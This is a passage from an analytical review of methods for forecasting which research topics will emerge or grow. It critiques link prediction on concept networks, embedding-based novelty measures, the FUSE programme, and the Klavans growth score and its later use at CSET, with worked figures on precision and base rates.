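Jung and Segev, in *Analyzing the generalizability of the network-based topic emergence identification method*, used a similar idea without clustering. They built 20 networks from 1.8 million papers on subjects ranging from business to diseases. They then trained a classifier on 15 measures of network structure to predict whether a group of existing topics would become the neighbours of a new topic or of an old one. The F1 score was above 0.91 in all 20 networks, and the classifier performed almost as well with only a third of the measures.

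This score comes from a test on equal numbers of new and old topics, up to 100 of each, with the largest neighbourhoods. In practice, new topics are much rarer. If 20 of every 1,000 groups lead to a new topic and the classifier gets 91% of each kind right, it will flag 18 groups correctly and 88 wrongly, a precision of 17%. Jung and Segev also took each group from the year the new topic appeared, then looked back at its earlier structure. A forecaster would first have to guess which topics belong together.

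### Predicting which concepts will be joined

Gracia traces a related idea to the information scientist Don Swanson. If some papers show that A affects B, and others that B affects C, then A may affect C even if nobody has written about it. Link prediction turns this into a statistical task. It takes a network of concepts as it stood in one year and ranks the unlinked pairs by how likely they are to appear together in a later paper.

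Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, built such a network from 143,000 papers on artificial intelligence published between 1992 and 2020. It has nearly 18 million links between 64,719 concepts, which a program extracted from titles and abstracts. They compared how well ten methods, several of them from a 2021 competition, predicted which pairs in lists of 10 million unlinked pairs would be linked one, three or five years later. Only about 1–3% of the pairs became linked in that time.

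The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen pair that became linked ranks above a randomly chosen pair that did not. Random guessing scores 50%. The best methods scored up to 93% using hand-designed measures, such as how many neighbours each concept has and how many the two concepts share, and they outperformed methods that learned their own measures.

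Some tasks required at least three papers to combine the two terms, and in these the AUC exceeded 99.5%. Krenn and colleagues ran extra tests to exclude duplicates and information leakage, but could not explain why the results were nearly deterministic. Three papers are still far from making a combination popular, and Krenn and colleagues mention predicting the fastest-growing links only as an alternative task. When the journal version came out in 2023, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light described predicting what researchers will work on as "just a first step" (*Artificial intelligence predicts the future of artificial intelligence research*).

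Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, tried to predict whether a new pair of concepts would be highly cited. Their concept network covers 37,960 concepts in optics and quantum physics and draws on 21 million papers. For each unlinked pair, a neural network used 141 measures of the concepts' links and past citations. It learned from pairs unlinked in 2016 and their citations by 2019, then forecast how many citations pairs unlinked in 2019 would have by 2022.

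The AUC was above 90% for most citation thresholds, but mostly because the network could predict which pairs of concepts would be linked at all. When Gu and Krenn tested how well it separated linked pairs with at most five citations from linked pairs with at least 100, the AUC fell to about 67%. Even this test was easier than a real forecast, because it left out the pairs in between. On the original task, the overlap between two concepts' neighbours alone gave an AUC of 89%, compared with 95% for all 141 measures together.

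Precision can also be low despite a high AUC when successes are rare. The 10 million pairs in the test averaged 0.029 citations, so at most 0.29% of them could have had ten or more. At one cut-off that Gu and Krenn report, the network found 83% of these pairs and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, so its precision was at most 2.4%. The top of the ranking is more useful, since the highest-ranked pairs received over 1,000 times as many citations as the average pair.

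A pair of concepts can be highly cited without being a research topic. One paper in the data, on single-molecule microscopy, mentions 12 concepts, so it contributes to 66 pairs, and Gu and Krenn credit each pair with all 38 of the paper's citations. A similar paper with 100 citations could make dozens of pairs high-impact, even if nobody wrote a second paper about any of them. The pair the network ranked highest for the future was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

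Both networks include some hindsight. Krenn and colleagues drew their concepts from papers up to 2020, and Gu and Krenn drew theirs from preprints up to February 2023, keeping only phrases that had appeared in at least six or nine papers. A forecaster in 2016 would not have known which new phrases would later appear often enough to be included. Synonyms are another problem. Gu and Krenn's list has separate entries for "neural network", "neural net" and "deep neural net", so a pair can look new when researchers have already studied it under another name.

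### From links to growth

Later studies add information that a plain network lacks. Marwitz and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models*, found that link prediction improves when the model also receives numerical representations of the concepts' meanings. *Time-Aligned Evolving Concept Graphs for Scientific Relation Forecasting* (2026) also forecasts the type of link, such as one method using or replacing another, because a joint mention does not show how two concepts are related. Shin and Whang (2026), in *Bridging Concepts*, forecast high-impact pairs in three computing conferences, including pairs with concepts absent from the training data.

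*Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to forecasting popularity. It uses a network of quantum computing concepts to predict whether two concepts will become linked and how many papers they will share. The number of shared papers required for a link rises with the size of the literature, from two a year until 1994 to seven in 2023. The final forecast is the product of the two predictions.

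The most informative follow-up is *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics* (Sui, Zhang and Lin, 2026), because it forecasts links and growth separately on the same 1.14 million papers. Sui, Zhang and Lin used a language model to extract concepts and label their roles, such as method or problem. They trained separate neural networks for links and growth because the growth network was worse at predicting links.

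To predict new links, they ranked about two million pairs that had not been linked by December 2019, each combining an active method with an active problem or object of study. The table shows how many of the top 100 pairs became linked within two years, alongside the result for a simple rule that ranks pairs by shared neighbours.

| Forecast date | All pairs linked | Top 100, shared neighbours | Top 100, neural network |
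|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 1.4% | 30% | 49% |
| December 2019 | 1.75% | 23% | 72% |

The network's precision in 2019 was 41 times the base rate but only about three times that of the simple rule. Gracia describes a similar contrast in a study by Tshitoyan and colleagues. They used the text of 3.3 million abstracts to predict which materials researchers would study as thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. Their top 50 candidates were eight times as likely to be studied within five years as a random material, but only three times as likely as a random material with a basic electronic property that thermoelectrics need.

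Many of the predicted links are less new than they appear. Among the 200 pairs that Sui and colleagues ranked highest in their latest forecast, 83% had never appeared together under their exact names. The share fell to 33% once they allowed for spelling variants and synonyms, and to 25% once they also counted concepts whose names contain both terms. When they repeated the earlier tests on pairs that were new by this strictest standard, precision was 36% for 2015 and 50% for 2019, still more than 40 times the base rate.

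Growth was harder to forecast. Sui and colleagues ranked established concepts by expected growth and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth. With their model, median growth in the two groups differed by 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.27 for an ordinary neural network with simpler inputs. For terms that had just appeared, the rank correlation between forecast and actual two-year growth was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect ranking. A simple comparison method scored 0.21. The correlation rose to 0.66 once a term had been in use for a year, so a term's early papers were far more informative than its place in the network when it first appeared.

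The model also underestimated the terms that grew most. It ranked the fast-growing terms of the recent AI boom first but predicted much less growth than occurred, and three attempts to correct this failed. The scores for new terms leave out many that never caught on, because the vocabulary includes only concepts with at least five papers. Sui and colleagues have committed to a forecast made from data up to December 2025 and plan to score it on papers from 2026 and 2027.

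Duplicate records can also create a false rise. Databases often list the preprint, conference paper and journal article from one piece of work separately. Such duplicates made up only 4.5% of the records but accounted for 83% of the sudden bursts of papers that Sui and colleagues detected before removing them.

### Changes in the words around a term

A topic can also change without a new link or a new name. In *Predictive Effects of Novelty Measured by Temporal Embeddings*, He and Chen (2018) tested whether the number of papers on a MeSH topic grows after the words around the term change. They took titles and abstracts from PubMed and replaced each heading's synonyms with a single label. For each year, they trained a model that represents every term as a list of 100 numbers, with similar lists for terms used in similar contexts. They then rotated the lists from different years to make them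 comparable.

A topic's novelty is 1 minus the highest similarity between its list for this year and its list for any of the previous seven years. If the highest similarity is 0.88, the novelty is 0.12, which is about average. Novelty is high when researchers discuss an old subject in a new context.

In 1984, for example, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported bacteria in patients with peptic ulcers, which doctors had blamed mainly on stress and lifestyle. The novelty of ulcer research peaked in 1986, and growth in the number of papers peaked in 1988. For the H1N1 influenza virus, one novelty peak came two years before rapid growth, but another came in the same year as the growth, 2009, when the virus caused a pandemic. These cases illustrate the measure but don't test it, because He and Chen chose them for being famous.

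The main test covered about 7,300 MeSH topics from 1996 to 2005. A regression estimated how a topic's novelty in one year relates to its growth in each of the next ten years, controlling for its current growth, age and field. All ten coefficients were positive and statistically significant, between 0.10 and 0.13, so a topic with novelty one percentage point higher grew about 0.1 percentage points faster in each of those years.

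This effect is very small. A difference of one standard deviation in novelty (about 4.6 percentage points) corresponds to about half a percentage point of yearly growth, while growth rates had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. All the variables together explained 1.7% of the variation in growth one year ahead and at most 0.7% in later years. With more than 70,000 observations, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

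The effect also varied over time. For 1991–1995 it was absent one year ahead and reached 0.27 seven years ahead. For 1996–2000 it was strongest in the first year, at 0.23, and then weakened. For 2001–2005 it was again absent in the first year. He and Chen suggest that new ideas take different amounts of time to spread, but a forecaster would need to know the delay in advance.

Two of He and Chen's choices may make the relationship look stronger than it is. They tried ten ways of setting the comparison window and kept the seven-year version because it gave the highest coefficients overall on the same data. They also used a regression that assumes a topic's novelty is unrelated to its other lasting characteristics. Two of their tests supported this choice, but a third, the Hausman test, rejected the assumption at every horizon. Part of the effect may therefore come from permanent differences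 between topics.

The sample is another limitation. He and Chen excluded most headings with few papers, using totals up to 2016, and required a topic's terms to appear more than 50 times a year in at least half of the years studied. These rules remove many topics that never took off, as well as most topics in their first years, when a forecast would be most useful. He and Chen accept that their measure cannot nominate emerging topics by itself.

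## A growth forecast for the whole scientific literature and its later record

Designers have tested most forecasting methods only on past data. One exception is a method that grew out of a US intelligence programme, did well in tests published in 2020, and went into a public tool at Georgetown University. The staff who ran the tool later found that only about one in ten of its forecasts came true.

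### The FUSE programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched the Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) programme in September 2011. The programme's basic hypothesis was that emerging technologies leave visible traces in public papers and patents (IARPA, 2011). The prime contractors were Columbia University, Raytheon BBN Technologies and SRI International. Their software had to process this literature in English and Chinese, pick out emerging technical terms in any discipline, and give evidence for each choice. IARPA wanted forecasts two to five years ahead.

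The main difficulty was deciding how to score the forecasts. Klavans and colleagues, who include the programme's founding manager, Dewey Murdick, recall that FUSE tried many approaches, including comparing rankings of document groups with expert opinion and rankings of technical terms with how often researchers later used them. Small counts produced erratic growth rates, results depended on where the scorers drew the line between emerging and not emerging, and later information leaked into the training data.

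The scores also had to make sense to analysts, so after consulting potential users the programme adopted the storm forecasters' standard of 33% precision and 50% recall, which gives a CSI of 25%. This target is easy to explain, but nobody derived it from what an intelligence analyst or a funder needs.

According to *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026), none of the teams fully met the accuracy requirements before FUSE ended in 2017.

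### Two maps of science

In their 2020 study, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick adopted the same target but forecast the growth of research communities instead of terms. They defined success as exceptional growth under their 8% rule.

The study uses two maps of the papers in Scopus. The first covers papers up to 2012 and has 91,726 communities, and its forecasts from 2013 and 2014 use no later citations. The second covers papers up to 2018, uses a newer clustering algorithm, and has 104,677 communities. It could be tested only on forecasts from 2015 or earlier, which benefit from hindsight because the map includes later papers. Results from the 2012 map are therefore better evidence of what a real forecaster could have achieved.

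### The four-part score

Klavans and colleagues tested ten indicators. Four described a community's stage of life, three its presence in leading journals, and three its size. They used probit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several inputs. They added the strongest indicator first, then the one that explained most of what remained, and stopped when further indicators added little. The result was this score:

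score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × paper recency + 0.100 × change in reference recency + 0.113 × papers in top journals

- **Stage** is 1 / (years since the community's peak share + 1). It equals 1 for a community at its peak, 0.5 a year later and 0.33 two years later.
- **Paper recency** is the average of 1 / (age + 1) over the community's papers from the forecast year and the ten years before it. A community that publishes the same number of papers every year has a recency of 0.27. If output grows by 10% a year the figure is 0.34, and if it doubles every year, 0.69.
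- **Change in reference recency** compares the age of the works that a community's papers cite now with the average over ten years. The difference is in standard deviations. A high value suggests that an old community has started to build on a recent discovery.
- **Papers in top journals** is the number of the community's articles that year in the 250 journals with the highest CiteScore, a measure of citations per paper from Scopus's publisher, Elsevier.

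The journal indicator came from an attempt to reproduce a well-known finding that papers citing unusual combinations of journals have more impact. Klavans and colleagues found that a few very influential journals accounted for most of the effect.

They transformed and standardised each of the four terms before adding them, so a value of 2 means two standard deviations above the average community that year. In 2014, for example, the community working on software-defined networks (computer networks that a central program controls) had values of 3.47, 5.03, 0.54 and 3.12. Its score was 1.01 + 2.38 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 3.80, the highest in computing. The score only ranks communities and doesn't predict how fast each will grow.

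Paper recency accounted for 63% of that total and had the largest coefficient in all eight samples that Klavans and colleagues analysed. The score mostly selects communities that have grown recently, and indicators of size added almost nothing to the regression once the other terms were included. Klavans and colleagues agree that the most obvious indicators, those based on publication trends, predicted best. They had no indicator of researchers entering or leaving a community, which they consider a serious gap because a community stops growing when more people leave than join.

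### Years since the peak

The stage term matters because exceptional growth almost never happens long after a peak. The table covers communities with at least 20 papers in the forecast year.

| Years since peak | Communities in 2013 (2012 map) | Grew exceptionally | Communities in 2015 (2018 map) | Grew exceptionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,397 | 17.9% | 4,585 | 22.9% |
| 1 | 2,379 | 6.7% | 2,155 | 7.9% |
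| 2 | 1,814 | 1.6% | 1,558 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1,555 | 0.6% | 1,354 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 1,464 | 0.4% | 1,258 | 0.2% |
| 5 or more | 14,693 | 0.04% | 11,990 | 0.04% |

In the 2013 data, 967 of the 1,177 successes were communities at their peak. Flagging every community at its peak, with no other information, would have given a precision of 18%, a recall of 82% and a CSI of 17%. This rule reaches about two thirds of the FUSE target, so it is a better benchmark for the full score than random picks.

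Stage predicts success partly because the outcome rule makes success harder for communities past their peak. The rule requires a community's share to grow by 8% a year, compounded from its peak through the next three years. A community now at its peak must therefore raise its share by 26%. One that peaked two years ago must exceed its old peak by 47%, and one that peaked five years ago must exceed it by 85%.

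### Results by field

Klavans and colleagues tested the score by flagging the highest-ranked communities in each field. They flagged 1.5 times as many communities as later grew exceptionally, to match the ratio in the storm target. The table shows the results for 2014 with the 2012 map. The base rates, the CSI and the last column are calculated from the published counts.

| Field | Communities | Successes | Base rate | Precision | Recall | CSI | Precision ÷ base rate |
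|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied physics | 2,451 | 139 | 5.7% | 46% | 68% | 38% | 8 |
| Computing | 3,261 | 172 | 5.3% | 43% | 65% | 35% | 8 |
| Biochemistry | 2,685 | 98 | 3.6% | 42% | 62% | 34% | 12 |
| Medicine | 5,466 | 113 | 2.1% | 35% | 51% | 26% | 17 |
| Basic physics | 877 | 10 | 1.1% | 36% | 50% | 26% | 31 |
| Engineering | 2,907 | 163 | 5.6% | 34% | 50% | 25% | 6 |
| Sustainability | 3,618 | 134 | 3.7% | 31% | 46% | 22% | 8 |
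| Infectious disease | 971 | 21 | 2.2% | 31% | 43% | 22% | 14 |
| Civics | 4,473 | 155 | 3.5% | 20% | 30% | 13% | 6 |

Six of the nine fields met the target. Across all nine, about 530 of roughly 1,500 flags were right, a precision of 35%.

The method had a lower CSI in medicine than in computing, but it did better in medicine relative to the base rate. A flagged community in medicine was 17 times as likely to succeed as the average one there, compared with eight times in computing. The basic physics result is fragile because the field had only ten successes. The method flagged 14 communities there, and five succeeded.

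The method performed worst in civics, which covers subjects such as law, economics and political science. Klavans and colleagues suggest that early signs of growth in civics and sustainability may appear in the popular media and on the internet before they appear in papers. They noticed that the method worked best in fields whose papers US patents cite most often, but don't claim that one causes the other. For fields with low scores, they recommend scenario planning, which prepares for several possible futures instead of forecasting one.

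These results still involve some hindsight, because Klavans and colleagues estimated the score's four coefficients from communities' growth after 2013 and 2014, and the table includes forecasts used in that estimation. This probably made little difference, since they estimated only four coefficients from more than 160,000 cases.

The length of the list is a bigger problem, because nobody in 2014 could have known how many communities would grow exceptionally by 2017. If a forecaster expected twice as many successes as occurred and flagged 1.5 times the expected number, the list would have three flags for every success. Even a perfect ranking would then have only 33% precision, and a ranking as good as the one in the table would have well below that.

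### Small communities

When Klavans and colleagues included communities with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year, neither map reached the target CSI of 25% in any year. They excluded these communities from their main results because users of the forecasts don't care about them, and because many seem to last only a few years and have few citation links between their papers.

The exclusion makes sense for a government agency looking for large changes, but it removes about two thirds of all communities, including topics in their first years. The 25% result therefore applies only to topics that many researchers have already joined.

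Even without small communities, the 2012 map fell below 25% for forecasts from 2010, 2011 and 2012. Klavans and colleagues could not explain the dip. They suspect either the way they added later papers or flaws in the older clustering algorithm, which placed about 86% of papers in the community they had the most links to, compared with about 94% for the newer algorithm.

### Ten forecasts in computing

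As an example, Klavans and colleagues used the 2012 map to list the ten computing communities with the highest scores in 2014. The growth rates are the yearly changes, up to 2017, in each community's share of all papers.

| Community | Score | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software-defined networks | 3.80 | 45.9% |
| Direct communication between devices | 3.60 | 27.8% |
| Mobile security and malware | 3.36 | 11.2% |
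| Event detection on Twitter | 3.36 | 9.3% |
| Nature-inspired optimisation | 3.33 | 17.9% |
| Computation offloading | 3.32 | 34.6% |
| Appliance load monitoring | 3.29 | 4.4% |
| Energy efficiency of cellular networks | 3.25 | −1.0% |
| Wireless charging of electric vehicles | 3.25 | 20.2% |
| Internet of things | 3.21 | 54.8% |

Eight of the ten grew by more than 8% a year. All ten were at their peak in 2014, so the stage term could not distinguish between them. The eight successes were probably easier to predict than most, since they come from the top of a list of about 260 flags in computing, of which 43% were correct. Klavans and colleagues chose computing as their example after it had met the target on both maps.

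Klavans and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2014 on the 2018 map, and only six of the top ten succeeded, even though that map included later citations. The most striking failure was a group of 80 papers on computing in general, with no clear theme, whose share fell by 77% a year, leaving about one paper after three years. Klavans and colleagues suspect that clustering with hindsight creates too many small communities, some of which look like young, growing topics. The five largest communities on the list all succeeded, but only one of the five smallest did.

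A subject's measured growth rate can also differ between the two maps. Research on software-defined networks grew by 46% a year on the first map and 25% on the second, and research on direct communication between devices grew by 28% and 14%. Both subjects passed the 8% threshold on both maps, but a slower-growing subject could pass on one and fail on the other.

Klavans and colleagues also published ten forecasts made from 2018 data, but Gracia found no later scoring of them.

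### A longer horizon and separate models for each field

Boyack and Klavans (2022), in *An improved practical approach to forecasting exceptional growth in research*, extended the forecast horizon from three years to four. At 8% a year, this raises the total growth required from 26% to 36%. Klavans and colleagues had written in 2020 that the extension would be justified once forecasts could reach a CSI of 25%. They doubted that the method would work beyond five years, because the structure of research seems to change faster than one would expect. The method is also poorly suited to forecasts of less than two years, because papers appear some time after the research.

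Boyack and Klavans released data on 20,747 communities, with 81 indicators and the outcomes three and four years after 2016. Anyone can use the data to repeat the regressions, although rebuilding the communities would require access to Scopus. The work was done under contract for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group where Murdick then worked.

Murdick and Klavans report that this research met the FUSE target in most fields, and that better maps of communities contributed more than better indicators did. Klavans is a principal at SciTech Strategies, the company that maintains the maps and models, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But the conclusion is consistent with the 2020 results, in which the two maps gave different growth rates for the same subjects.

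The group later built a separate model for each of 26 fields and smoothed the indicators over time. On the 20,747 communities, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 39.6. If these figures are CSI percentages, and the list of predicted successes was still 1.5 times as long as the number of actual successes, precision rose from about 41% to 47% and recall from about 61% to 71%.

Some of this gain may be luck. The group chose two indicators for each field from 123 candidates, which allows 7,503 pairs. The average field had about 800 communities, and only about 34 of these would have grown exceptionally at the 2013 success rate of 4.3%, so one pair could easily look best by chance. Testing the same indicators on a later forecast year would show how much of the gain is real. Fields may well differ in what predicts growth, though, and Murdick and Klavans also found that separate models for each field improved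 their results.

Their 2026 work predicts how many citations the average paper in a community will receive, rather than the community's growth. It uses 28 indicators, including the rate at which authors leave, which the 2020 score lacked. The models explain 67% of the variation between communities on a map of papers from 2014–2018 and 73% on a map of papers from 2017–2021. When Murdick and Klavans applied the equations from the later map to the earlier one, the equations explained 60%. That shows the relationships are fairly stable, but forecasters have to do the reverse and apply old equations to new data.

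These percentages are weak evidence of popularity, since a topic's papers can gain many citations while the number of papers stays the same. Murdick and Klavans say the model can separate areas of higher and lower impact but cannot forecast individual breakthroughs.

The 2020 study grouped papers into communities by direct citation, which assumes that communities stay fairly stable. For the new maps, Murdick and Klavans instead cluster papers by shared references and build a fresh map every three years, because they see splits and mergers as signs that a new problem is taking shape. On the 2018 map, for example, one community worked on editing images with generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks compete. By 2021 it had split into communities on filling in missing parts of video, biometric security, video compression, and controlling the network's internal representation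 of an image.

Such splits make growth forecasts hard to score. If a flagged community has become four, a scorer could add up the papers in all four, follow only the largest, or keep assigning new papers to the old community. The same forecast could succeed under one method and fail under another, so a forecaster needs to choose the method before the outcome is known.

### The forecast in public use

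CSET used a version of the four-part score in its Map of Science, a public tool that groups research papers into clusters. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (2021) describes this version. The study identified 600 AI clusters with at least 20 papers in a year and forecast that 161 of them would grow exceptionally. Those 161 clusters contained 39% of AI research from the United States, 36% from China, 29% from the European Union and 28% from Japan.

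CSET also applied the forecast to the whole map and flagged 4,187 clusters. By comparison, 50,076 clusters had grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years. CSET considered the forecast list more selective because the forecast uses more than an increase in papers. The two counts also differ because recent growth, unlike forecast growth, did not have to start from a cluster's peak.

The tool's record was poor. *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the CSET project that runs the map, reports that the model's precision over time was only about 10%. The CSI can never exceed precision, so it was at most about 10%, well below the FUSE target. If that precision applied to the list of 4,187 clusters, about 420 of them grew exceptionally.

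How bad this result is depends on the base rate. ETO notes that fewer than 9% of the clusters in its later training data grew exceptionally. If the rate was close to 9% among the clusters the model originally chose from, the model was hardly better than picking at random. If it was 4%, a flagged cluster was still two and a half times as likely as an average one to grow exceptionally, compared with about nine times as likely in the 2020 study.

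The low precision also weakens the comparison of regions. A region's share of papers in flagged clusters shows how much it works on topics that resemble past successes, but many of those topics won't grow. Precision may have been higher for artificial intelligence than for the whole map, as it was for computing in the 2020 study.

### Why the precision may have fallen

ETO does not explain the drop from 35% to 10%, so the following reasons are conjecture.

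Klavans and colleagues used only Scopus, and their 2012 map averaged about 420 papers per community. ETO's Map of Science uses a different database. According to its *Documentation*, the map sorts hundreds of millions of publications into nearly 92,000 clusters, an average of more than 2,000 each, and groups papers by the similarity of their text as well as by citations. An indicator that works for a community of 420 papers may work less well for a cluster five times as large, because the larger cluster probably mixes growing subjects with stagnant ones.

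The size filter may have differed too. The study of funding portfolios kept the minimum of 20 papers, but ETO gives no minimum in its definition of extreme growth. If the public tool flagged small clusters, its results should resemble those of Klavans and colleagues when they included small communities and missed the target every year.

The pandemic probably made forecasts from around 2019 and 2020 less accurate. ETO says that COVID-19 reduced publishing rates worldwide. Using shares instead of counts corrects for a general decline, but a surge in papers on one disease still lowers the share of almost every other topic. Many clusters with good prospects would have missed the 8% threshold, and some that rose during the pandemic would have shrunk sharply soon afterwards.

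In a live forecast, forecasters also have to decide how many clusters to flag before anyone knows how many will succeed. The 2020 test instead used the true number. If CSET expected more successes than occurred, its list was too long, which lowered its precision even if the ranking was as good as before.

Late indexing may also have affected live forecasts. If a growing community's latest papers are missing, its share appears to fall, and the stage term drops from 1 to 0.5 as if the community had passed its peak. Its score for paper recency, the term with the most weight, also falls. Klavans and colleagues avoided much of this problem because they tested their forecasts years later, when the data were more complete.

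CSET could check some of these explanations by reapplying the old score to its clusters, with and without a minimum of 20 papers, and calculating precision separately for each forecast year. Low precision in every year would point to the database or the clusters, and a sudden drop beginning in 2019 would point to the pandemic.

### The replacement

ETO first tried to improve the probit model by removing indicators that were not statistically significant. It then chose a neural network with 141 features because the network brought "huge gains in predictive power" on test data. The features include past publication counts, the number of preprints and review articles, international collaboration, and the age of the cluster. An analyst could read the probit model's four coefficients, but the network has many that are hard to interpret. FUSE had wanted forecasts that its users could explain, and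 ETO acknowledges that the simpler model was easier to explain.

ETO trained the network on forecast years 2015 to 2022, with data going back to 2000. It stopped at 2022 because it needed three more years to see the outcome, and it included years before the pandemic so that the network would not learn only from an unusual period. It also standardised each feature separately for each year, so that a value from 2025 means the same as one from 2015 relative to other clusters.

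ETO repeated the successful clusters in the training data until successes and failures were balanced, so that the network could not score well by never predicting success. This makes the network overestimate the chance of success. If 9% of clusters succeed, each success has to appear about ten times. Similar clusters with a real 9% chance of success then include as many successes as failures in the training data, so the network estimates their chance at 50%. Since it flags any cluster with an estimated chance above 50%, it will flag any cluster whose real chance is above about 9%.

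That threshold is too low to maximize CSI. A method with a CSI of 25% should flag only clusters with a chance above 20%. Balanced training therefore tends to give long lists with high recall and low precision, unless ETO raises the threshold afterwards. ETO replaced the old model because of its low precision.

The larger concern is that the test cannot show whether the network would work in years outside its training data. ETO trained the network on 80% of the clusters and tested it on the other 20%, which kept the test clusters' own histories out of the training data, but both sets cover the same years.

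The network's forecast from 2019 depends on what happened up to 2022, because it learned from the training clusters which kinds of research grew during the pandemic and was then tested on other clusters from the same period. Clusters are also related, so if one on COVID-19 vaccines is in the training set and one on COVID-19 testing is in the test set, they will probably rise and fall together. A forecaster in 2019 could not have known which research would grow by 2022, just as a forecaster in 2025 does not know which will grow over the next three years.

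Standardising each year's features solves only part of this problem. It corrects for changes across all fields, such as a general increase in preprints, but not for changes in how a feature relates to growth. For example, a high share of preprints might have been a sign of growth in 2018 but have since become normal in fields that are not growing.

The clusters may also reflect hindsight. Unless ETO rebuilt the map for each forecast year, its 2015 clusters were based partly on citations made after 2015. Klavans and colleagues proposed avoiding this by building a map from data up to one year, then using its communities as the starting point for the next year's map, and so on. Each year's forecast would then rely only on what was known at the time.

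ETO could already run a stricter test with its data. At the end of 2022, outcomes were known only for forecasts made up to 2019. ETO could train the network on forecasts from 2015 to 2019, use it to flag clusters at the end of 2022, and compare the flags with growth up to 2025. It could also run the old probit model and a simple rule, such as flagging every cluster at its peak, on the same data. If the network did much better than both, the gain would probably carry over to real use.

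In its July 2026 update, ETO used data up to the end of 2025 to forecast growth in 2026, 2027 and 2028. The flagged clusters include one on models that combine vision and language to control robots and another on artificial intelligence agents in space exploration. ETO will be able to judge these forecasts in 2029, once the papers from 2028 are in the database.

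## New topics that never became popular

ETO trained its network both on clusters that grew and on clusters that did not. Many other studies start from topics that are already popular and look for what they had in common beforehand. Such studies cannot show how often topics with those early signs become popular.

### Why successes alone mislead

Studying only the topics that became popular can make fast early growth look like a better predictor of popularity than it is. Suppose that 1,000 new topics appear and 100 of them become popular. Suppose also that 80 of those 100 grew fast early on, as did 360 of the 900 that failed. A study of the popular topics alone would find fast early growth in 80% of them, but only 80 of the 440 fast-growing topics, or 18%, became popular.

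Early growth is still informative. Of the fast starters, 18% succeed, which is nearly twice the base rate of 10%, while only 20 of the 560 slow starters (3.6%) do. How informative early growth is depends on how many failed topics also grew fast early. The table varies that number and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Failures that grew fast early | Chance of success, fast starters | Chance of success, slow starters |
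|---|---|---|
| 9 of 900 | 90% | 2% |
| 360 of 900 | 18% | 4% |
| 720 of 900 | 10% | 10% |
| 810 of 900 | 9% | 18% |

A study of only the 100 successes would produce the same 80% in all four cases, even though early growth is an excellent sign in the first row, useless in the third and a bad sign in the last.

Rotolo and colleagues call the missing comparison group a "counter-factual sample" of technologies that could have emerged but did not. They also warn that studies with long time windows can overlook technologies that briefly look promising and then fail.

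It is hard to tell which failed topics could have succeeded, which makes it hard to choose a comparison group for the successes. Almost any sign of activity will separate successes from topics that nobody took seriously, but the same sign may look worthless if the group includes only near misses. For a forecaster, the right group is every topic that was on the list of candidates at the forecast date.

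### Prediction and cause

"Counterfactual" more often means what would have happened to the same topic in other circumstances, which is a separate question. In the invented example, suppose funders gave grants to all 440 fast starters, and 40 of the 80 successes would have failed without the money. Then a fast starter's chance of success was 18% with grants and would have been 9% without them.

Forecasters should use the 18% if they expect funders to carry on as before, but funders need the difference between the two figures to judge whether the grants are worthwhile. The failed topics cannot be used to estimate that difference, because every fast starter received a grant. The randomised funding experiment that Willis proposed would measure it.

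Rotolo and colleagues list funding, research programmes, regulation, communities of practice and the distribution of power among those involved as likely influences on which technologies emerge, and call for more systematic research on them. Cheng and Weinberg (2025), in *Marginalized and Overlooked?*, studied one such influence in biomedicine and found that researchers make too little use of new ideas introduced by women, partly because the women are less well connected than men. Their statistical design controls for lasting differences along two dimensions, to separate the effect of who introduced an idea from other factors. Forecasters could improve their predictions by taking this neglect into account, but funders who acted on those predictions would make the neglect worse.

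### Two studies of new headings

A thesaurus contains headings that few people write about as well as popular ones, so it provides a comparison group. Lu (2020), in *What Kind of Research Topics Emerged in the Biomedical Domain?*, took 89 headings added to the MeSH thesaurus in 2001 and 2002 and counted their papers up to the end of 2017. The median heading had 58 papers. The most popular, with 1,391, was a method of testing cancer drugs on human tumours transplanted into mice or rats. Genetically modified food had 1,156 papers, and metapneumovirus, which causes respiratory disease, had 964.

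The five least popular headings had between two and four papers each, and all five named organisms. Lu concludes that researchers pay less attention to organisms that have no direct effect on people. However, a rarely used heading is not always a failed research topic, because in four of the five cases most of the papers were under a related heading. "Hyperotreti" had two papers, while its narrower heading, "Hagfishes", had 453. The shrub *Astragalus gummifer* had two, but tragacanth, the gum it produces, had 99. "Primate T-lymphotropic virus 2" also had two, and the human form of the virus had 572. The fish order "Esociformes" had four, and one of its families, "Esocidae", had 194.

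Lu and colleagues automated the selection and extended it to 2010, then followed the resulting 1,279 headings to the end of 2019. The number of headings varied widely by year, with 478 from 2006 and only 20 from 2001. They sorted the headings into four groups according to whether a heading reached 25 papers in a year and stayed at that level. The table shows the six categories with the clearest results. Its last column gives the share of headings that ranked in the top quarter by total papers among headings from the same year.

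| Category | Headings | Sustained | Not sustained | Fluctuated | Not yet emerged | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 299 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 262 (88%) | 15% |
| Diseases | 45 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 31 (69%) | 16% |
| Chemicals and drugs | 773 | 211 | 74 | 54 | 434 (56%) | 24% |
| Phenomena and processes | 72 | 27 | 7 | 4 | 34 (47%) | 42% |
| Techniques and equipment | 40 | 19 | 4 | 4 | 13 (33%) | 53% |
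| Technology, industry, agriculture | 13 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 (15%) | 85% |
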